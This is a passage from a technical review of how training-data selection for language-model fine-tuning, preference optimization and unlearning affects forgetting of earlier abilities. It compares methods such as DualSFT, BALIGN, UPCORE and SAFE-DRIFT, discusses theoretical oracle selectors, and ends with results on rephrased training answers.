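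The comparison is still not at equal gain. A model trained on a random subset for longer, or at a higher learning rate, would have learned more code, and nobody measured how much it would have forgotten by then. Training on all the data can also work as well as training on the DualSFT subset. TALR, a method from Lin and colleagues that uses all the data but gives surprising tokens less weight, matched or slightly beat DualSFT's data selection on both measures in all three models.

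### What self-distillation adds

Step 3 is a form of self-distillation, which normally means training a model to reproduce its own earlier predictions. DualSFT uses it only to choose, so it can protect old abilities only through the choice. Chen and colleagues removed or replaced this part of the score on Llama-3.2-3B, in the version of DualSFT that also limits training to 5% of the weights:

| What stands for retention in the score | General ability | HumanEval |
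|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.28 | 42.07 |
| Distance from the base model's weights | 48.84 | 42.89 |
| The same distance, weighted by Fisher information | 49.93 | 43.50 |
| Self-distillation | 50.54 | 43.70 |

Compared with full training, the version with no retention term avoided 36% of the loss in general ability, and the version with self-distillation avoided 94%. That 58-point difference overstates the benefit of self-distillation, which mostly undid harm caused by choosing examples purely for the target. Such examples caused more forgetting than a random tenth of the data, which had scored 50.35 with every weight free to change. No run combined random examples with a limit on the weights, so it is unknown whether selection with self-distillation does better than random selection.

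Removing the curvature term from the score lowered general ability by 2.97 points, and removing self-distillation lowered it by 3.26. Both changes also lowered the HumanEval score. Removing self-distillation should have raised that score if it simply traded learning for retention. Perhaps self-distillation also steers the selector away from examples that are poor training data for any purpose. The ablation changed the choice of both weights and examples, so we can't tell from it how much of the effect comes from the data.

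Chen and colleagues also checked how well the scores predict the result of training. They ranked 64 small subsets by predicted improvement on the combined target and retention objective, trained on each, and compared this ranking with the ranking by actual improvement. The rank correlation was 0.90 after 10 steps, 0.76 after 500 and 0.66 after 1,000. Training on a tenth of Magicoder takes about 520 steps, so the scores are still informative at the end of the run, but less so than at the start.

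### Which preference pairs do the damage

Kim and colleagues studied direct preference optimization (DPO), where each example is a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. DPO minimises $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, and

$$m = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

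They argue that three features make a pair risky.

The first is the base model's preference, measured as the difference in average log-probability per token between the two answers. If the model already strongly prefers the right answer, it has little to learn from the pair. DPO still pushes as hard on that pair as on any other at the start of training, because $m$ is zero for every pair. Reversing a strong preference for the wrong answer takes a large change in the weights.

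The second is a difference in length. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the average log-ratios per token, $\bar r$ is their mean, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length and $\bar\ell$ is the average length, then

$$m = \bar r\, \Delta\ell + (r_w - r_l)\, \bar\ell$$

If the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 increases $m$ by 2, even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. The third feature is vocabulary shared with general benchmarks. Kim and colleagues expect this overlap to make the gradients interfere with the model's old abilities.

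To test each feature, they sorted pairs from HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons of chatbot answers, into five equal groups and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group separately. Each table cell lists average forgetting across five benchmarks, followed by the gain in how often the model ranks held-out pairs correctly.

| Group | By base model's preference | By difference in length | By shared vocabulary |
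|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

Every group has the same number of pairs, so the 3.4-point range in the first column comes from the choice of data. Most of that range comes from the riskiest fifth, which is also the group the model learned least from. Forgetting barely changed with shared vocabulary, so the theory about shared vocabulary does not explain forgetting, though it did predict which pairs the model would learn less from.

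The selection rule, BALIGN, scales each of the three risks to between 0 and 1, adds them with a weight on the third, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. For Llama, a preference for the right answer counts three times as heavily as an equally strong preference for the wrong one. Computing the scores takes one pass through the base model and no gradients. These are the results, again as forgetting and gain:

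| Training pairs | Llama, helpfulness | Qwen, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
| 5%, random | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
| 5%, LESS | 4.68 / 2.50 | 1.68 / 0.77 | 2.02 / 3.94 | 1.59 / 4.51 |
| 5%, OGS | 1.07 / 2.09 | 0.83 / −0.26 | 1.62 / 6.17 | 2.03 / 3.94 |
| 5%, BALIGN | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

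Compared with training on all the pairs, BALIGN avoided 83% to 91% of the forgetting and produced a larger gain in every column. Random selection avoided 51% to 80% of the forgetting. As on Magicoder, LESS caused more forgetting than random selection in every column. OGS, which was designed for ordinary fine-tuning, caused less forgetting than random selection only for helpfulness, where it also produced a smaller gain.

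BALIGN's advantage over random selection is clearer for learning than for retention. In the first column, forgetting was 1.23 points lower with BALIGN, but 1.10 of those points come from HumanEval, where the difference is nine problems out of 164. On instruction following, the model trained on randomly selected data scored 1.7 points higher. Kim and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random subsets, so a gap of this size could be due to chance. They also measure gain only by how well the model ranks existing answers, and improvement there doesn't necessarily mean it writes better answers.

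### Pruning what a model should unlearn

Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to remove knowledge, such as facts about a private person. The target pool is a "forget set" of items to delete, and any other loss is collateral damage. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *UPCORE*, compared forget sets on different topics and found more damage when the model's internal states for the questions were more spread out. Neither the model's confidence nor the similarity of the gradients showed a strong correlation with damage. UPCORE therefore removes outliers:

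1. Run each question through the model and record the internal state at its last token, in the next-to-last layer.
2. Build an Isolation Forest, a collection of trees that split the points again and again at random values of random features. A point that ends up alone after few splits is an outlier.
3. Drop the 10% of questions with the highest outlier scores.
4. Apply any unlearning method to the rest.

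They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with six topics of short factual prompts and six of trivia questions. Every run also trained on a separate topic that the model was supposed to keep, so part of the protection came from the loss itself. Their utility measure is the harmonic mean of the probabilities that the model gives to correct answers it should still know, adjusted for length. The other columns show word overlap with the reference answers. These are the results for the factual prompts after ten epochs of gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set:

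| Forget set used | Facts to delete | Related questions | General facts | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.872 | 0.433 |
| All | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.446 | 0.182 |
| Random 90% | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.499 | 0.211 |
| UPCORE's 90% | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.528 | 0.350 |

UPCORE avoided 67% of the loss in utility, while random pruning avoided 12%. But with either kind of pruning, the model lost nearly all its answers to related questions. UPCORE's advantage is also smaller when measured over a whole run. Patil and colleagues plotted utility against deletion at successive epochs and measured the area under the curve, which was 0.387 for UPCORE, 0.353 for random pruning and 0.343 for no pruning. On the trivia questions, the areas were 0.147, 0.136 and 0.135. Still, UPCORE had the largest area with all three unlearning methods they tried.

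The model lost the pruned facts too, although it never trained on them. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed how small a part of the forget set can be enough. They removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with a method that scrambles its internal states on dangerous text. A random 5% of the forget set worked almost as well as all of it if training continued beyond the usual single epoch. A random 1% needed over 70 epochs. Seventy passes over 1% of the data equal roughly 70% of one full pass, so the amount of training seems to have mattered much more than the variety of the examples. They found the same effect with another unlearning method and on a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books.

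The disappearance of UPCORE's pruned facts therefore doesn't show that it selected well, and random pruning removed them just as thoroughly. UPCORE's advantage is that it causes less collateral damage than a random subset of equal size. In Pal and colleagues' biology tests, MMLU scores were about the same for every subset size, so a smaller forget set didn't protect general knowledge by itself. Despite the redundancy in the forget set, Patil and colleagues saw their biggest improvement from pruning only 10%, with a dip at 20% and little change beyond 30%.

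### Abilities that nobody listed

A selection method can only protect the abilities that its score represents. BIDS needs examples of every ability it should balance, and OGS needs a gradient that represents general knowledge. Kim and colleagues tuned BALIGN's weights on held-out parts of the same five benchmarks used to test it. DualSFT needs no list of abilities, but its held-out prompts come from the target data, so on Magicoder it preserves the base model's predictions about code. Any of these methods could maintain the model's benchmark scores while damaging an ability the benchmarks don't test, such as its command of Thai.

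Testing a short list of abilities may be enough if abilities tend to decline together. Joshi and colleagues found that using three of nine abilities led to the same training settings as using all nine. But their runs varied the settings and training method, not the examples selected, and changing the examples can affect abilities differently. BALIGN's Llama model did better on code than the model trained on randomly chosen examples, but worse on instruction following. UPCORE preserved most of the utility score but hardly any of the related knowledge. A developer who wants a short list should choose it using runs on different subsets, and keep some abilities off the list to test the final model.

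## What an oracle selector could know and what it could not change

DualSFT, BALIGN and similar selectors rely on rough estimates of how examples will affect old abilities, so a better selector might prevent more forgetting. Imagining selectors with perfect information helps show how much more. A target oracle would predict exactly how training on each possible subset changes the target score. A retention oracle would also predict the effect on every other ability. Nobody has built either, and many papers use "oracle" for something much weaker.

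### Oracles that other selectors can beat

Nagaraj, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, use the word for a model that chooses its own training data. Their selector compares individual tokens:

1. Train a scoring model briefly on a random 5% of the pool.
2. Run a few examples of the target task through it and give each token a weight. The weight is high if the model draws on only a few other tokens when it processes this one, or draws heavily on this one when it processes others.
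3. For each distinct token, use these weights to average the model's internal states wherever the token occurs in the target examples. The average is the token's "fingerprint".
4. Compare the tokens of every example in the pool with the fingerprints, combine the average and the highest similarity into one score, and keep the top 5%.

Scoring needs no gradients, so selecting from 270,000 examples took 4.4 hours on one GPU, compared with 35.8 hours for LESS. Nagaraj and colleagues then compared two ways of choosing data for a model. In "TRIM-Oracle", that same model scored the pool, and in the alternative, Llama 2 7B scored it.

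| Training data | Llama 2 13B: MMLU | BBH | TyDiQA | Mistral 7B: MMLU | BBH | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.14 | 49.57 | 53.87 | 60.12 | 53.00 | 57.62 |
| 5%, random | 53.16 | 46.48 | 51.81 | 60.10 | 53.12 | 55.18 |
| 5%, chosen by Llama 2 7B | 54.50 | 49.83 | 56.70 | 60.40 | 55.50 | 60.43 |
| 5%, TRIM-Oracle | 54.10 | 50.02 | 54.12 | 61.72 | 56.12 | 59.83 |

BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and TyDiQA consists of questions about passages in several languages. On TyDiQA, Llama 2 13B scored 56.70 when trained on data selected by the smaller model and 54.12 on data it selected itself. TRIM-Oracle came second in three of the six comparisons. A true target oracle would always pick the best subset of a given size, so no other subset of that size could score higher. TRIM-Oracle tests only whether a model does best with data it selects itself, so its scores are not an upper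 bound on what selection can achieve.

The same experiments show how much a target oracle might help. Llama 2 7B scored 38.30 on BBH before fine-tuning and 42.84 after training on the whole pool. With 5% subsets, seven of nine selection methods produced scores below 38.30, one of them as low as 34.70, although BBH was among the tests on which Nagaraj and colleagues wanted to improve performance. Only LESS (39.45) and TRIM (39.73) raised the score above 38.30.

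Two pretraining studies use "oracle" for a measurement. In *MATES* (2024), an example's oracle influence is the effect measured after training on that example for one step. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, train on two examples in turn and measure the combined effect. These measurements cover only one or two steps of training.

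| What "oracle" refers to | What it knows | What it can bound |
|---|---|---|
| A model that scores its own data | Its own internal states | Nothing |
| A measured influence | The effect of one or two training steps | Nothing beyond those steps |
| An oracle that follows training as it happens | What the model has learned so far | Learning speed |
| A target oracle | The target score after training on each subset | The best target score |
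| A retention oracle | Every ability after training on each subset | The best trade-off between learning and forgetting |

### Data aimed at one benchmark

Nothing in a target oracle's objective penalizes side effects. Pretraining experiments give some idea of what happens when a selector becomes very good at choosing data for one target. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduced BETR, a method from researchers at Apple that selects text by its similarity to benchmark questions. BETR ranks a sample of 10 million documents by similarity to each question and gives each document its best rank for any question. It then trains a fast classifier to predict which documents would land in the top 10% and uses the classifier to filter the whole collection.

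They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens of text matched to either one of ten standard benchmarks or all ten. The table shows four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark the text was matched to | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 68.2 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| LAMBADA | 53.1 | 75.5 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 52.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 59.2 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
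| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 67.0 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 74.0 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

The model trained on text selected for LAMBADA scored 26.2 on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25. Five of the ten models trained on text selected for a single benchmark averaged less than the 56.0 of a model trained on unfiltered text. Selecting text for all ten benchmarks gave the best average but lowered scores on tests outside the ten. In longer runs of 1.4 trillion tokens, a model trained on text selected this way scored 66.5 on the ten benchmarks and 44.2 on 39 others, while a model trained on text chosen by an ordinary quality filter scored 64.8 and 46.3.

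The experiments pretrain models from scratch, so they don't measure forgetting. The LAMBADA model never learned what MMLU tests, but a base model that already has the knowledge might keep it when fine-tuned on unrelated text. The experiments still show that better information about the target can make a model worse at other things.

### An oracle for learning speed

Zhang and Du (2025), in *Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics*, describe an oracle that nobody could implement. In their theory, a task consists of many patterns, and the strength of the $k$-th pattern in the data falls off as $k^{-b}$, with $b$ greater than 1. The model learns strong patterns first. After training for time $t$, the number it has learned grows as

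$$k^*(t) \propto t^{\rho/b}$$

where $\rho$ depends on how the model learns. A static selector chooses the data once, before training. If it can increase the share of any kind of example by at most a constant factor, it can strengthen each pattern by at most that factor. The exponent $b$ therefore cannot fall. Selection can speed up learning for a while, but the long-run rate stays the same.

Zhang and Du's oracle continuously drops the patterns that the model has already learned and spreads their weight over the rest, so that $k^*(t)$ grows as $t^{\rho}$. With $b = 2$ and $\rho = 1$, learning ten times as many patterns takes 100 times as long with static selection and ten times as long with the oracle. This would require perfect knowledge of what the model has learned so far and continuous redistribution of weight over infinitely many patterns.

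The oracle sets a limit on how quickly a model could learn a task through changes to the selection. This limit doesn't cover retention, because in this theory a learned pattern is never forgotten. In real fine-tuning, dropping every example the model already handles well could remove the ones that preserve its old behaviour. Reweighting a pool cannot introduce a kind of example that the pool lacks, and this simpler result does apply to retention.

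### What a pool's examples can add up to

For a single small training step, we can work out exactly what selection can achieve. Let $L_k$ be the loss on ability $k$ and $\ell_i$ the loss on training example $i$. To first order, a step on example $i$ with learning rate $\eta$ lowers $L_k$ by

$$e_{ik} = \eta\, \nabla L_k \cdot \nabla \ell_i$$

A negative $e_{ik}$ means harm. A step on a weighted mixture of examples uses the weighted average of their gradients, so its effect on ability $k$ is

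$$E_k = \sum_i w_i\, e_{ik}, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

A selector controls the weights $w_i$ and gives a weight of zero to any example it leaves out. No weight can be negative, because a negative weight would train the model to make an answer less likely. An oracle with perfect information can choose the best weights, but it cannot change any $e_{ik}$.

Suppose the pool contains three kinds of example and there is one old ability to protect:

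| Example | Effect on target | Effect on other ability |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| b | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If each oracle may choose only one kind, the target oracle picks a. A retention oracle that must avoid harm picks c, which gives 0.4 less target gain than a. If the retention oracle may mix kinds, it does better with two parts b to one part c, which gives a target gain of 0.73 and no change in the other ability.

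Without c, the oracle has no safe choice, because a mixture with a share $s$ of a and the rest b changes the other ability by $-0.1 - 0.4s$, which is negative for every $s$ from 0 to 1. Its best option is b alone, which loses 0.1 for a gain of 0.8. Training half as long halves both numbers, so the model still loses an eighth of a point for each point it gains.

Suppose the developer may use an example d from outside the pool, with effects (0.1, 0.9). A mixture of 90% b and 10% d changes the other ability by $0.9 \times (-0.1) + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$. The target gain is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$, about the same as with the best mixture of b and c. Outside data is therefore unnecessary if the pool already contains something like c. If it doesn't, adding a small amount of d keeps the other ability unchanged, which no selection from a and b could do.

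With several abilities to protect, it is harder to tell by eye whether a harmless mixture exists, but linear programming gives an exact test. No mixture can raise the target without harming some ability if, and only if, there are penalties $\lambda_k \ge 0$ such that every example in the pool satisfies

$$e_{i,\text{target}} + \sum_{k} \lambda_k\, e_{ik} \le 0$$

A penalty of 8 works for a and b, because $1.0 - 8 \times 0.5 = -3$ and $0.8 - 8 \times 0.1 = 0$. No penalty works for c, since both of its effects are positive.

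A mixture of examples can be harmless even when every example in it does harm. Take two examples whose effects on the target and two other abilities are (1, 1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5, 1). Each damages one of the other abilities, but an equal mixture of the two has the effect (1, 0.25, 0.25). A selector that rejected every harmful example would discard both. A retention oracle therefore has to evaluate whole subsets and consider each ability separately. Yang and colleagues prove a related result for training in stages: two subsets with the same immediate gain can leave the model with different losses on the next task.

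An oracle asked only to preserve old behaviour would simply select nothing, so the developer also has to set a minimum target gain.

### An oracle with a limit on drift

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, come closest to a formal retention oracle. They look for the small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, that helps the target most while barely changing the model's predictions on a set of reference prompts:

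$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ -g_T \cdot \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F_R\, \Delta\theta \le \rho, \quad \|\Delta\theta\| \le \epsilon$$

Here $g_T$ is the exact gradient of the target loss. The matrix $F_R$ is the Fisher information on the reference prompts, which measures how strongly the predictions react to a change in each direction. The quadratic term approximates the KL divergence from the base model, $\rho$ is the most drift the developer will accept (unrelated to Zhang and Du's $\rho$), and $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. When both limits restrict the solution, it is

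$$\Delta\theta^* \propto -(F_R + \alpha I)^{-1} g_T$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the two limits. With $\alpha = 1$, a direction to which the reference predictions are insensitive keeps its full share of the target gradient, while a direction with a sensitivity of 24 keeps one twenty-fifth.

This oracle chooses a change in the weights, but a selector can only choose examples, so SAFE-DRIFT selects the subset whose average gradient is closest to $\Delta\theta^*$. The pool may not contain a subset that matches it. The drift limit also counts improvements as drift. In the example above, c raises the other ability by 0.2, and the change in predictions behind that gain would count toward the limit.

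Jung and colleagues tested the method with OLMo 2 7B models. In one experiment, they selected 25% of a pool of 2,000 medical questions to improve scores on MedQA, a medical exam, while protecting truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and freedom from social bias (BBQ). According to their diagnostic, 77% of the pool helped the target partly through directions that also affected the reference predictions. The results are changes from the base model in percentage points:

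| Subset | MedQA | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +3.3 | −6.9 | −2.6 |
| DSIR | +3.9 | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| LESS | +2.1 | −6.2 | +1.4 |
| Diverse gradients | +2.7 | −8.0 | −7.1 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | +1.5 | −3.8 | +0.7 |

SAFE-DRIFT lost the least on TruthfulQA, but it also gained the least on MedQA. For each point gained on MedQA, it lost 2.5 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 2.1 for the random subset. On these two tests, training more gently on random data might have worked as well. SAFE-DRIFT's advantage on BBQ is 3.3 points, but the standard deviations there are about as large.

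When Jung and colleagues chose dialogues for emotional support, only 8% of the pool showed such a conflict on the diagnostic. Fine-tuning on each subset raised scores on both GSM8K and MMLU. Even the random subset produced gains of 6.4 points on GSM8K and 3.0 on MMLU, so a selector had no average loss to prevent on these tests.

SAFE-DRIFT's strongest result comes from code training, where the behaviour to preserve was the model's score on StereoSet, a test of stereotypes. Jung and colleagues compared SAFE-DRIFT with other selectors that mixed in 10% or 20% of old examples. SAFE-DRIFT used no old examples, yet it changed the predictions on reference data the least and had the largest target gain. Selection from the target pool can therefore beat a plain form of replay, at least for one narrow behaviour, though the comparison did not include SAFE-DRIFT with replay added. SAFE-DRIFT's advantage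 over selectors without replay was less consistent. It had the lowest actual drift on only two of five models, and with OLMo 2 7B a random subset gained slightly more on HumanEval (13.6 points against 13.2). The StereoSet scores are also inconclusive. They moved by 0.15 points with SAFE-DRIFT and 0.54 with random data, but both figures varied by more than half a point between seeds.

### When effects do not add up

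The limit on mixtures depends on effects adding up, which they do only approximately. Take one step on example 1 and then one on example 2, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ at the starting point. Besides the two separate effects, the loss on ability $k$ changes by an interaction term:

$$\eta^2 \big( \nabla L_k^\top H_2\, g_1 + g_1^\top H_k\, g_2 \big)$$

$H_2$ and $H_k$ describe the curvature of the losses on example 2 and ability $k$. The first part arises because the model has already learned from example 1 when it reaches example 2. If the two examples are near-duplicates, the model usually learns less from example 2. The second part arises because the two moves combined can do more or less damage than the sum of what each would do separately.

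Smaller steps don't remove these interactions from a run of the same overall length. Halving the learning rate makes each interaction a quarter as large, but the run then needs twice as many steps, which form about four times as many pairs.

The evidence from short training favours additivity. In *MATES*, examples' measured influences were similar whether they came from batches of one or 16, as long as the model was in the same state. Jung and colleagues used gradients at the start of training to predict drift. As they varied the drift limit, the rank correlation between predicted and actual drift was 0.97 in the medical experiment and 0.67 in the dialogue experiment.

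Additivity breaks down as the number of examples grows. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) distinguishes a group's estimated effect on test loss, which is a sum over its members, from its actual effect, which requires retraining to measure. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) points out that fast methods for finding influential groups assume additivity and have no guarantee. Yu and colleagues found that selection by individual influence began to differ from selection by group influence after about a hundred examples, fewer than a batch contains in modern pretraining.

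Yu and colleagues then trained a small model to predict how pairs of examples interact. Similar examples partly cancel each other's effects. On a suite of 22 tasks, a 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 30.7% with data chosen this way, 30.3% with data chosen by individual influence, and 29.5% with random data. The examples do interact, but accounting for this added 0.4 points here.

They can also reverse the direction of an effect. If effects added up, random 5% subsets would on average move BBH in the same direction as the whole pool. In Nagaraj and colleagues' experiment, training on the whole pool raised BBH by 4.5 points, but training on random subsets lowered it by 1.2. Early training may have disturbed the model's answer format before later training taught it anything useful, though Nagaraj and colleagues don't test this.

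A weaker version of the limit holds over a long training run. With small enough steps, the total change in an ability is the sum of the changes at each step, evaluated at the model's current weights. If every example in the pool harms the ability at every point in training, no choice or ordering of examples can avoid harm. If a penalty of 8 also satisfies the inequality at every point, the total loss is at least an eighth of the total gain. But measurements at the base model can't establish either condition, because an example that is harmful at the start may become harmless later, or the other way round.

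### Searching for the best subset

Even someone who could measure the effect of any subset exactly could not try them all. A pool of 100 examples has about 17.3 trillion subsets of size 10. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that checking them at a microsecond each would take about 200 days, and checking subsets of size 11 about four and a half years. If each check were a one-minute fine-tuning run, the subsets of size 10 would take 33 million years on one machine.

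The usual shortcut is greedy selection, and Konrad and Kuschnig show how it fails on a line fitted through five points. The task is to find the three points whose removal changes the slope most. The greedy method first removes the point with the largest individual effect. That point isn't among the best three, but the greedy method never puts back a point it has removed.

For this kind of regression, they found an exact method that needs only a few passes over the data. The change in slope is a ratio of two sums, so the search becomes a series of simple rankings. A fine-tuned language model's score has no such form. These obstacles make an oracle harder to build, but they don't weaken the limit, because an oracle has all the answers by definition.

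Some researchers have approximated a target oracle by training on a few subsets and testing the results. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches over recipes that filter, combine and deduplicate a pool of 90,000 examples. The search starts with three recipes that keep small, medium and large shares of the pool. It then proposes variations on a good recipe, predicts which is most promising, and fully fine-tunes and evaluates a model using that one. After 15 full runs, it returns the best subset seen. On three small base models, this gave a higher average over four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks than training on the full pool, random recipe search or any single selection rule.

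*HARP* (2026) arranges the pool in a hierarchy, trains on representative groups of examples, and chooses a subset based on how each run performs on a validation set. Its two versions averaged 64.2% and 63.5% accuracy, against 54.7% for training on the full pool. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts the choice of data using gradients computed through the training run. It reduces the loss on one set of target examples and keeps a separate set for validation. Its subsets beat both LESS and the full data on MMLU and BBH, though the margin on MMLU was only 0.8%. All three methods choose data to improve target performance. Wu and colleagues also report results on two tests of reasoning about graphs, but their search did not use those tests to choose data.

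### Choosing by a score that contains noise

A real selector has only benchmark scores, which approximate the abilities they measure. Suppose 15 subsets are equally good and a developer picks the one with the best HumanEval score. With 164 problems and a true pass rate of 50%, each score has a standard error of 3.9 points. If the errors were independent, the winning score would be, on average, about 6.8 points above the true pass rate. Errors on the same questions are partly shared, which reduces this exaggeration, but searching over more subsets increases it. Retention scores have the same problem, because the subset that appears to cause the least forgetting is selected partly for chance results on the tests.

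In *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) split the error of a model trained on a selected subset into the error that would remain with the best subset of that size and the extra error from failing to find that subset. They then construct classification problems in which a good subset always exists but no selector can reliably find it.

The construction uses many rare facts with links between them, so that a learner can work out a missing fact from others. The hard test questions concern only some of the facts. An oracle knows which ones and keeps just the examples needed to derive them. A selector without that knowledge has to preserve all the facts, and a subset smaller than a third of the pool has no room for them. For a pool of $n$ examples, a validation set of $v$ examples and a subset that keeps a share $\lambda$ of the pool, the expected error on some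 problem in the family is at least

$$\frac{\lambda\,(1/3 - \lambda)^2}{264} \cdot \frac{n}{n+v}$$

The extra error disappears only if the validation set is much larger than the pool. But the guaranteed extra error is tiny, about 0.002 percentage points when a tenth of the pool is selected with no validation data. The theorem proves that perfect selection is impossible in general, but gives no reason to expect a large extra error in practice.

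Their calculation in the other direction is more useful for planning. A validation set of roughly $\lambda n/\epsilon^2$ examples is enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the best of all possible subsets, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For selecting a tenth of a 100,000-example pool with a tolerance of five percentage points, that is about 4 million validation examples. Comparing a short list of subsets takes far fewer.

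Inane and colleagues respond by looking for a subset that produces nearly the same trained model as the full pool. Like any faithful coreset, this subset would also reproduce the forgetting caused by training on the full pool.

More questions reduce noise but cannot reveal damage to an ability that none of them tests. The BETR experiments separate the two problems. Matching text to the benchmarks' training questions gave an average of 62.3, and matching it to the actual test questions gave 62.4, so BETR gained almost nothing from seeing the test questions. The model still did worse on the 39 other benchmarks than one trained on ordinary filtered text. A retention oracle avoids this problem only because it knows the effect on every ability, including those nobody has written a test for.

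### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to approximate a retention oracle by training on many subsets of one pool, testing old abilities after each run and choosing the subset with the best trade-off. Chen and colleagues trained on 64 small subsets but measured retention only on held-out target prompts. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) tabulates how much different fine-tuning tasks make a model forget individual earlier examples, but it compares whole tasks rather than subsets of one pool.

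Kim and colleagues' 15 runs on fifths of their preference data allow a very small oracle comparison. Among these groups, a target oracle would choose the one that produced a gain of 4.02 points and 0.52 points of forgetting. A retention oracle allowed to accept a gain of 3.33 points would choose the one that produced 0.08 points of forgetting. That choice would reduce the gain by 0.69 points and forgetting by 0.44 points, though without repeated runs, differences this small may be noise. In this pool, the group with the highest target gain already caused fairly little forgetting.

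A larger version looks feasible if the runs are short. The *MATES* experiments included a regression that estimated each example's influence from the measured effects of 16-example batches. A similar regression could be fitted to short runs on random subsets of a target pool, using losses on several old abilities as well as the target. In Yu and colleagues' pretraining experiments, measuring influences took 3% to 4% of total computation. If abilities rise and fall together across subsets, as Joshi and colleagues found they do across training settings, a few tests of old abilities might be enough for this first stage.

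The regression would estimate each example's effect on each ability, and the penalty inequality would then show whether any mixture of examples from the pool is harmless near the base model. Because the effects are no longer additive in longer runs, the most promising subsets would still need full training runs, with random subsets of the same size as controls and new questions for the final test.

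## Harm that lies in the responses and tokens of an example

Even a retention oracle can only keep or drop each answer as written. An example's gradient is a sum over the tokens of its answer, and those tokens can have very different side effects. Suppose an example raises the target score by 1.0 and lowers the score for another ability by 0.5, and most of the damage comes from two oddly chosen words. Dropping the example would avoid the damage but lose the gain. A developer who rewrites the answer, or leaves those two words out of the loss, might keep most of the gain and avoid most of the harm.

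### The same problems with different answers

To see how much the wording matters, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, trained models on the same two tasks with different answers. The tasks were MBPP, a set of short Python problems with 374 for training, and the competition problems in MATH. They used three kinds of answer:

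- **Ground truth:** the reference answers that come with the dataset.
- **Self-Output:** the model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and they kept the least surprising one that was correct.
- **Rephrase:** the model saw the reference answer and rewrote it in its own style, and they discarded rewrites that came out wrong.

They trained with LoRA and tested four other abilities, using GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (science questions), BIRD (writing database queries) and the task they had not trained on. Each cell below gives the average change on those four tests, then the change on the target task, both as percentages of the base model's score. The last row shows a masking method that uses the reference answers.

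| Training answers | Gemma 2 2B, Python | Gemma 2 2B, maths | Llama 3 8B, Python | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | −38.2 / −21.8 | −36.7 / −22.8 | −34.7 / −2.2 | −14.1 / −17.8 |
| Rephrase | −3.2 / −4.7 | −14.1 / −28.8 | −5.3 / −9.6 | −1.1 / +4.8 |
| Self-Output | −8.1 / +5.7 | −1.7 / +9.1 | +3.1 / +1.6 | +0.3 / +9.6 |
| Ground truth, masked | +0.4 / 0.0 | −2.9 / +7.8 | −0.2 / +3.2 | −0.3 / +6.4 |

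Rephrasing tests more directly than Self-Output whether wording causes the harm, because it keeps most of the problems and the content of their solutions. It avoided 62% to 92% of the loss on other abilities. Self-Output also changes which problems are in the training set. On MBPP, Llama solved only 57% of the problems in its 32 attempts, so the rest dropped out and the model trained on problems it could already solve.

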